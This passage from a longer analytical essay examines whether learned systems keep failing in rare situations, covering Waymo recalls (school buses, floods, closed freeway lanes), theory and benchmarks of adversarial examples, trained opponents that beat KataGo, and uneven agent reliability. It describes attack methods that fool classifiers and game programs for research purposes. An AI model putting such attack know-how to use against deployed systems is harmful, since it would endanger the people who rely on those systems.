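An independent study found a similar but weaker result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small,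 the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they kept only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads that involved the automated systems of Waymo and other companies.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 81% up to 2024 and 82% up to mid-2026, so its advantage does not appear to be growing quickly, though differences in method could hide a modest improvement. Other people cause some of these crashes, which limits how far better driving by Waymo's cars can reduce the total. Nearly half of its remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. The average record therefore shows a large safety gain but little about whether rare failures are dying out.

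### Failures that came back after a fix

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software. One keeps the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The other predicts what other road users will do, and the August software release changed it. After the change, the software sometimes classified a stopped Waymo car as blocking the bus and moved it on.

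Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed a formal recall in December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. The failure occurred in an ordinary situation. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times every week.

A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the regulator did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. That could be true even if the update had helped a great deal, because the fault lasted only about two months before the fix and the regulator had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. For example, if the cars had passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the next eight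 months of school, most of the violations would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60%. The actual numbers are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. The update did not end the violations, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it reduced them.

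At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The software had flagged the case as uncertain, so the failure belongs to the car and remote worker together, and it is poor evidence that people would have done better.

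In the flooded-road failure on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car also correctly detected the hazard, which was water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. It slowed down but kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy of keeping cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while engineers worked on a permanent one.

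The most repeated failure has been driving into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, updated their software and began returning to freeways on June 25.

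The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but Rivers reports three more incidents on November 9. On November 10, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

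California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo withdrew from freeways across the country and filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), also a Reuters report, Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. Waymo filed a separate recall after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. The company had already completed the software update for that fault.

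### Safer on average, with sharp failures left

These two bodies of evidence are compatible. Suppose a fleet cuts ordinary injury crashes from 1,000 to 180 but adds ten injury crashes of a kind that human drivers almost never cause. There are still 810 fewer injury crashes overall. That total matters a lot in deciding whether the cars should be on the road. But it is a poor measure of brittleness, because a large improvement in everyday driving can hide a few abrupt failures.

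Driving into closed lanes is a fairly clear case of brittleness. A car that handles intersections far better than people do can enter a construction zone at speed, and other cars with the same software may make the same mistake that day. People make this mistake too, but one driver's poor judgement doesn't spread to thousands of others. This supports the comparative claim, but only for one system in one kind of situation. Shared software also has an advantage, since Waymo can correct every car within two weeks and no one can do the same for human drivers.

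In Koopman's heavy tail, engineers fix each failure and then meet a different one. Waymo's publicly known failures fit this description imperfectly, because they are mostly repeated failures in familiar situations, such as school buses and roadworks. They would fit better if a new layout of cones is a new kind of situation for the software, which it may be even if a person would call it the same one. Recalls are also a biased sample. A regulator is more likely to notice a fault that recurs than 50 unrelated failures that each happen once, so a heavy tail could exist without appearing in the recall record.

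Restricting where the cars drive is sensible, just as it is sensible for a human driver to stay at home in a flood, but it reduces failures without showing that the system can now handle the situation. While Waymo's cars stay off freeways, their closed-lane incidents will fall to zero whether or not the software improves. Expansion can add failures even if the cars are not getting worse in cities they already serve, such as Phoenix. Waymo now offers rides in more than ten cities and has plans for London, Munich and Singapore, but its safety comparison covers only five metropolitan areas.

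The record therefore supports a limited version of the practical claim. One of the most experienced driverless fleets in the world still handles some situations badly, and some of its fixes have not lasted. This does not show that every future learner will have the same trouble, because some of it was not a necessary result of learning from finite experience. Part of the school-bus fault came from a design choice that engineers could change, and part of the later record came from a human mistake.

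### What would show that the tail is running out

To test whether rare failures die out, researchers could count failures by kind, including those that hurt nobody, for a fixed set of roads and weather conditions. This would be better evidence than a falling number of crashes per mile, which would not be enough for the reasons above. If new kinds appeared less often as the miles accumulated, and few failures were the only one of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate would indicate that the next failure was unlikely to be of a new kind. In the heavy-tailed case Koopman describes, most failures would continue to be one-offs.

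The same record would need to show how often the cars met each situation and which software they were running. School buses could be tested quickly. If Waymo's cars encounter them 3,000 times a week, ten weeks without a violation would show, by the rule of three, that the failure rate was below about one in 10,000. Freeway closures would take longer. There were eight incidents in the 37 days up to November 6, or about one every four and a half days. Two weeks without an incident after a fix would therefore show that the rate had fallen, but showing a 90% fall would take about 20 weeks. Both figures assume a similar amount of freeway driving and independent incidents, but the actual incidents have come in clusters. Even a fairly long quiet period can be misleading if the cars meet different roadworks later. Fourteen weeks passed between the return to freeways in June and the first incident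 in the November recall.

Each new city tests whether rare failures are dying out in general or only on familiar streets. If they are dying out in general, the cars should have fewer new kinds of failure in their first million miles in the tenth city than they did in the fifth. Waymo could check this in its own logs, but outsiders mostly cannot, because federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not the miles they drive. The IIHS researchers concluded that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

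## Whether small deliberate changes can always fool a learner

Most hazards that Waymo's cars meet are unintentional. Reliability is harder to achieve when someone wants to fool the system, because an attacker can search for its mistakes. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often too slightly for a person to notice. A mistake that occurs once in ten million random cases hardly matters to an ordinary user, but an attacker who finds it may be able to trigger it every time.

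*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that two groups of researchers first demonstrated adversarial examples in 2013. By 2018, new attacks had broken most of the proposed defences. These failures could mean that any system that learns from finite experience can be fooled this way, or only that systems built with current methods can.

### The geometric argument

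Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the space has 500 dimensions, so each point is a list of 500 numbers. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a deliberate search along the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

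The explanation is that in many dimensions almost all of a sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√n in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere. The arrangement that keeps these errors furthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the edge of the cap is at a height of

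2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.10

A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about a tenth of a radius from a mistake. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21 radii. With 150,528 dimensions, as in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, a 1% error rate would put the nearest mistake about 0.006 radii away.

This argument applies to any classifier that makes some errors, regardless of how it works. A similar result holds for inputs made of n yes-or-no values. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker who can change on the order of √n of them can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. If n is 10,000, √n is only 100.

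Shafahi and colleagues extend the argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. They prove that, with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets a random image of that class wrong or gives a different label to some point within a distance ε of it. U measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. The cube for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels is about 55 from corner to corner, so a change of length 1 is small.

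### Assumptions that real images may not meet

Real images are far from evenly spread, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. If a class fills only a small part of the cube, U is large and the guarantee weakens. At ε = 1, the guarantee disappears once the class fills less than about one part in 3,400 of the cube. At ε = 10, the threshold is about one part in 10^275. A class whose pixel values each stayed within half of their range would fill only one part in 10^925, so it would have no guarantee even at ε = 10.

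Having more dimensions does not by itself make a learner easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarging pictures of handwritten digits from 28 to 56 pixels a side by repeating every pixel. This quadruples the number of dimensions, but the picture and the change needed to fool every possible classifier both double in length, so the change is no smaller relative to the picture. They also found that small photographs with about as many dimensions as the enlarged digits were much easier to attack, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures the size of a change.

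Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their theorem could explain failures on handwritten digits. They built a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to a mistake was only 1.3. The geometry of this task therefore allows a classifier about five times as robust with a similar error rate. Zhao also doubts that the geometry of spheres is enough to explain adversarial examples in practice.

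Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make the opposite assumption, that the data occupy a thin sheet inside the space of all pixel settings. A classifier can then be right everywhere on the sheet and wrong just off it, in any of a great many directions. This is another case of underspecification, because all the training data come from the sheet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that some methods become robust with dense enough samples, including adversarial training, in which the learner practises on attacked examples. However, they show that adversarial training uses samples inefficiently.

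The general theorems apply to people too, because they make no assumption about what kind of system is classifying. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) explores what they would imply for human vision. If real images met the theorems' assumptions, people would be as vulnerable to small changes as machines, so the geometric argument does not support the claim that machines are easier to fool than people.

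### What robustness costs

The theorem about spheres also does not imply that a classifier that makes no errors is vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues produced such a classifier by training a simpler network, suited to the task, on 50 million examples. When they trained the same network on only a million examples, its estimated error rate was about one in 10^20, but 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the range required for a perfect solution, so there were still errors for an attacker to find. Vulnerability was avoidable on this task, but avoiding it took far more data than getting an excellent test score.

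Gilmer and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness requires more data. To see why, suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels. The ideal cat is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, the ideal dog is the reverse pattern, and every actual picture adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner keeps one labelled picture as a template and checks whether new pictures match it. It is right more than 99.9% of the time, because slight agreements across 10,000 pixels add up. If an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.3, the learner's accuracy falls to about 20%. The template is mostly noise, and its effects cancel out on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can exploit it. Averaging four pictures to make the template raises accuracy under the same attack to more than 99%.

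Robustness may also require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, for a broad class of noisy data, a network needs roughly as many parameters as there are examples to fit the data. To fit it smoothly, so that a small change in the input cannot change the output much, the network needs roughly the number of examples multiplied by the dimension of the data. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, this is about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000, or fewer if the pictures vary in fewer directions.

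A third possible drawback of robustness is lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, cites a 2019 analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues found this trade-off to be inherent. In the toy example, suppose the attacker can shift each pixel by 2, enough to turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern. More data then no longer helps. Suppose each picture also has one large feature, such as ear shape, that the attacker cannot change but that matches the label only 90% of the time. A learner that relies on the ears is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. A learner that classifies 99% of untouched pictures correctly has to rely on the pixels, and it can classify at most 9% of attacked pictures correctly. The trade-off arises because the attacker can reverse useful evidence, so it need not exist in tasks where the attacker cannot change that evidence.

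The pixel pattern in this example is good evidence about the label, although a person would see only noise. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that real networks rely on features of this kind. As *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) notes, they showed that models can learn from adversarial changes themselves. Networks trained on pictures whose labels matched only the adversarial changes still did much better than chance on ordinary pictures. On this view, a network fooled by an adversarial example is following a rule that does predict the label in training. A preference for the features that people use would have to come from the network's inductive bias.

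### Trained opponents against superhuman Go programs

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat one fixed version of KataGo. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% even when KataGo used ten million.

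The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of large ring-shaped groups of stones. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to beat several superhuman programs the same way without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. By May 2023, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports, KataGo beat the original opponent in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new opponents against this and two other defences:

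| Version of KataGo or defence | Search steps per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 version, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, against a different kind of trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 version, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

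These results are bad even though Go is a favourable case for robustness. As Tseng and colleagues point out, the rules leave an attacker few options, and the program trains to beat an opponent, so robustness should not reduce its ordinary skill. People easily learn to defend against the ring. The different network design also failed, which suggests the problem is how these programs train. They practise against copies of themselves, which share their weaknesses.

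The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the opponents it had practised against. Training the opponent that won 42% of its games took about a quarter as much computing as training the program itself. Another opponent took less than 5% as much, and it won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. What the program learned from one version of the ring did not carry over reliably to the next, though a human player would hardly notice the difference. There seems to be no later public test of KataGo against newly trained opponents, so it is unclear whether current versions would do better.

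Go is a finite game with no hidden information, so it has a perfect strategy. No opponent could trick a program that followed it, just as nobody can trick someone who has mastered noughts and crosses. Go therefore cannot show that vulnerability is inevitable. Whether a learner can come close enough to perfect play after a finite amount of practice is an open question. The results do support the comparative claim, since KataGo loses through blunders that people would not make. However, the opponents trained against a frozen program, whereas a person who kept losing in the same way would change tactics.

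### Robust accuracy on image tests

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks on image classifiers. Bunzel gives these figures for the most robust model on each of three tests, where an attacker can change every pixel by a small fraction of the brightness range:

| Test | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best accuracy of any model without attack |
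|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 3.1% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 3.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.6% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so unlisted ones may do better. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet, although one of the 30 robust ImageNet models scored slightly higher than its ordinary counterpart.

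Making a model larger does not by itself protect it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three undefended vision models with 21 million to 300 million parameters, and their scores on finding matching photographs all fell below 1.6%. A defence that reduces each picture to a few brightness levels restored the scores to between 72% and 89%, with the largest model recovering best. But the attack was not tailored to the defence, and many earlier defences failed only once attackers adapted to them.

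Larger networks are harder to fool when their training includes attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to their results on CIFAR-10. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The forecast assumes 2024 training methods, so better algorithms could make it obsolete.

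Part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, they scored 90.5% on average, close to the predicted ceiling. The attack had spoiled 727 of the pictures, some of which now looked like a different animal even to people. With those 727 removed, the model scored 79.5% and the people 96.5%. The human scores overstate how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people.

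Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on visible changes, such as coloured masks, that were not tailored to any one model. Having ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2 percentage point drop in the attacks' success rate, and having ten times as many parameters with a 13.4 point drop. At those rates, lowering the success rate by ten points would take roughly 1,500 times as much data or a model about six times as large, although the two effects overlap because larger models usually had more data. Six people who labelled masked pictures stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest masks, while several of the five models compared with them did much worse with the lightest masks.

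A classifier can resist small changes and still categorize pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but the design guaranteed an average of 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair had to match. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

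### What would settle the question

Small deliberate changes cannot fool every possible learner, because the sphere task and simple board games have solutions with no errors for an attacker to find. For photographs, the logical argument depends on how concentrated real images are, which nobody knows exactly. Researchers could extend the check on handwritten digits to photographs by looking for hypothetical sets of errors that are as common as a real classifier's but further from most images. If such sets exist, better training could in principle make classifiers more robust without making them more accurate. Otherwise, classifiers could become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors.

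The practical claim is well supported for existing systems that face a determined attacker, but much less so for systems that may never face one, such as a program that sorts family photographs. To find out whether the weakness is permanent, researchers could track the computing power needed for a successful attack as a share of that used to train the system. In attacks on Go programs, this share ranged from under 5% to about 26%. If it rose well above 100% over several generations, with attackers free to study each finished defence, the vulnerability would look like a fault of early methods. If it stayed low while the systems' ordinary skill kept growing, that would be good evidence of a deeper limit.

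To show that machines are easier to fool than people, researchers would need to test people with attacks designed for them, and search for those attacks as hard as they do for attacks on machines. Until someone runs that test, the results on images show that machines fail where people do not, but they leave out changes that would fool only people.

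## Whether larger models and broader data remove the sharp edges

Many failures that once looked permanent have gone away as models grew and trained on a wider range of data. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, recalls that language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago but solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics this year. AI agents have also improved at practical work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, at least as well as the professional who was paid to do it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed it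 on 15.8%.

Many of the failures seen in 2022 turned out not to be inherent. But a rising score can have two explanations. A network that used to miss cows on beaches may have learned what a cow looks like anywhere, or its new training data may include thousands of cows on beaches. If it has generalised, it should also recognise a cow on an ice floe, whereas if its data just cover more cases, it will still fail abruptly outside them. A test made of beach photographs cannot distinguish these explanations, because the network would do well on it either way.

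### What happened with image classifiers

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers on ordinary tests and on shifted ones, such as photographs from a different source. On most shifts, the two scores rose together so regularly that one could predict a model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. Better models therefore did better on these shifts too, but they still lost about as much accuracy as the trend implied. The pattern was weaker for some artificial distortions and for images of tissue from different hospitals.

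CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, was far above this line. It learned from 400 million pictures and their captions, collected from the internet, instead of from a fixed set of labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues, who built it, compared it with an ordinary network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test | Ordinary network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
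| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this robustness, including the amount of data, the captions and the training method. They found that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause and that the others contributed little or nothing.

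Variety could have helped in either way, since the internet contains plenty of sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures, until the rest were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's training photographs are. CLIP did worse on some tests when retrained on the remaining pictures but still did well overall, so near-copies of the test pictures could not explain its success. In 2025 the same group removed whole styles, and a model trained on natural photographs, without sketches or paintings, lost much of the advantage on those styles.

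The two results are compatible. What CLIP learned from broad data carried over to pictures moderately unlike its training examples, but it did well on a whole style that the tests treated as new largely because its training data already included that style. Most of the improvement on sketches therefore probably came from this coverage, although the tests were designed to measure generalisation.

### A threshold in the variety of tasks

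A small experiment shows that broader training can produce real generalisation. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks that each had a hidden rule, which multiplied ten input numbers by ten fixed weights and added the results. The network was given about 50 worked examples of a rule and had to predict the answer for one more input without further training.

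A rule's ten weights give a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the angle between two directions measures how different two rules are. The researchers trained 12 networks, each on all the rules within a certain angle of one fixed direction. The angles ranged from 15° to 180°, which includes every direction. Networks trained on a range narrower than about 120° did well inside the range and poorly outside it. Above that threshold, they did about equally well on every rule, even those almost exactly opposite the centre of their training range. When the examples contained random noise, the threshold rose to about 135°.

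An ideal predictor for the training distribution would have failed here. It would give no probability to rules outside the training range, so it could at best choose the nearest familiar rule. The networks generalised because they did not learn this ideal and in effect gave some probability to rules they had never met, as universal induction does by design. Narrow training made networks brittle outside their range, but it also let them predict well on familiar rules from fewer examples than a standard general-purpose method needed.

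The threshold is more demanding than it sounds. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a range of 120° contains about 94% of all possible rules, and 135° contains more than 99%. Networks trained within 45°, which contains less than 1% of the rules, already had some success outside their range, but far from full success. The researchers also trained 480 more networks, varying the number of different rules from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few rules memorised them and failed even on new ones from the same range. Generalising to the whole space required many rules, spread widely.

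All these rules have the same simple form, though Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in some nonlinear problems. Nobody knows how to measure the angle between tasks such as drafting a contract and repairing a database, so the experiment cannot show whether current language models are above or below such a threshold.

### A puzzle model that fails on the easiest boards

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small language model with a very sharp edge. Bhatia trained it to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data were a million randomly scrambled boards, each followed by the moves a fixed algorithm used to solve it. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new scrambled boards. Memorisation cannot explain this, since there are more than ten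 trillion possible boards.

Yet the model failed on a board that was one move from solved. It made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them.

Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the million training boards most likely included none. Any board could have appeared in training, so enough examples would in principle have exposed the fault, but it would have taken about 31 trillion examples to have a 95% chance that at least one started from a particular board.

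A simple lack of experience does not explain the failure. Every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the end and finishes at the solved board, so the model had seen those positions a million times, but always after a long series of moves and never at the start. This suggests that the model learned a rule that depends on how a solution usually unfolds, although a rule that depended only on the current board would have fitted the same data. Testing on the 3,000 boards could not have shown which rule the model had learned.

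Bhatia notes that people show the opposite pattern, managing easy boards long before hard ones. The example therefore supports the comparative claim, though only for one small model that had learned nothing else. A developer who knew about the fault could probably remove it by adding easy boards to the training data. That fix would again rely on coverage, and somebody would have to think of including easy boards.

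### Where current agents stand

The largest models train on such broad data that its edges are harder to find, but their performance is still very uneven. The Center for AI Safety tested models on the Remote Labor Index and found that they were no less successful on projects that take people longer. The models finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

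Some of the failures were hard to see. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge calibrated on earlier models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Part of the rise in the index also comes from giving the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts, so the trend does not measure the effect of broader training alone.

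OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's own researchers hand to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the trend by length:

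| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. However, the mix of tasks changed over those months. If researchers learned which jobs not to give the agents, the success rate would have risen even if the models had not improved.

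Outsiders have also found that models are improving quickly but still fall short. Epoch, an organisation that studies AI, tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February a researcher there tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best two models averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks, with credit for partly finished work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

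### Whether newer agents are more reliable

An average success rate does not show whether an agent will succeed tomorrow on a task it completed today. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that succeeds four times in five on every task scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are right 80% of the time, but only the second lets a user learn which tasks to trust it with. The measure treats reliable failure as consistent, so it is only useful alongside accuracy.

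One study used twelve measures of reliability, covering consistency, sensitivity to changed conditions, warning of failure and the harm done by mistakes. Over 24 months of releases, the models' overall reliability rose much less than their accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on simulated airline customer service and hardly at all on general assistant tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. Consistency stayed low, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both settings. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and does not always use the same one.

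Size and newer training did help with other things. The most recent models broke far fewer of the customer-service rules, although their most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable.

Errors in the tests caused some of the apparent unreliability. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and when the researchers removed those tasks, the models' warnings of failure looked better in almost every case. An agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The study also used only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and did not include Fable 5, which made the largest gain on the Remote Labor Index. The study is good evidence that accuracy can rise without an equal rise in reliability, but it does not show how reliable the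 newest models are.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap between tests and use. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Extrapolations from its results suggest that the best models of September 2026 should have completed 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that 27 hours is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data, which implies a figure of about 12 minutes.

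The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a quarter of the jobs people give agents cannot be done as described, no agent can reach 80% on them. The 27-hour figure is also a reconstruction from other scores. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain by impossible tasks alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) agree in the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

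### Practice environments and real work

Lee attributes the unevenness to the "sim-to-real gap", a robotics term for the difference between a simulation and the world. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor stays still. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way, because if the simulated friction between hand and hammer is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Programming and mathematics are like walking, since a computer can run code or check a proof in training exactly as it would outside it. Most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well, so Lee doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

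In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer takes the stronger view that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those they trained on. Even a small change to a familiar kind of task, on this view, can make them fail outright or follow the letter of the instructions while missing the point. Kruer argues that developers can teach a model almost any task with a clear measure of success, but only one task at a time, and that experts who can specify success precisely are scarce and expensive. These are judgements from experience, and Kruer gives no measurements.

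People who expect scale to close the gaps can point to the trends. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, projected that AI would soon complete tasks that take people years. The Epoch researcher who failed to automate his job in February expected AI to manage it by the end of the decade, which does not seem reckless given the October scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a video generator, Veo 3, that could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. But the same report notes that models able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad still could not reliably tell the time.

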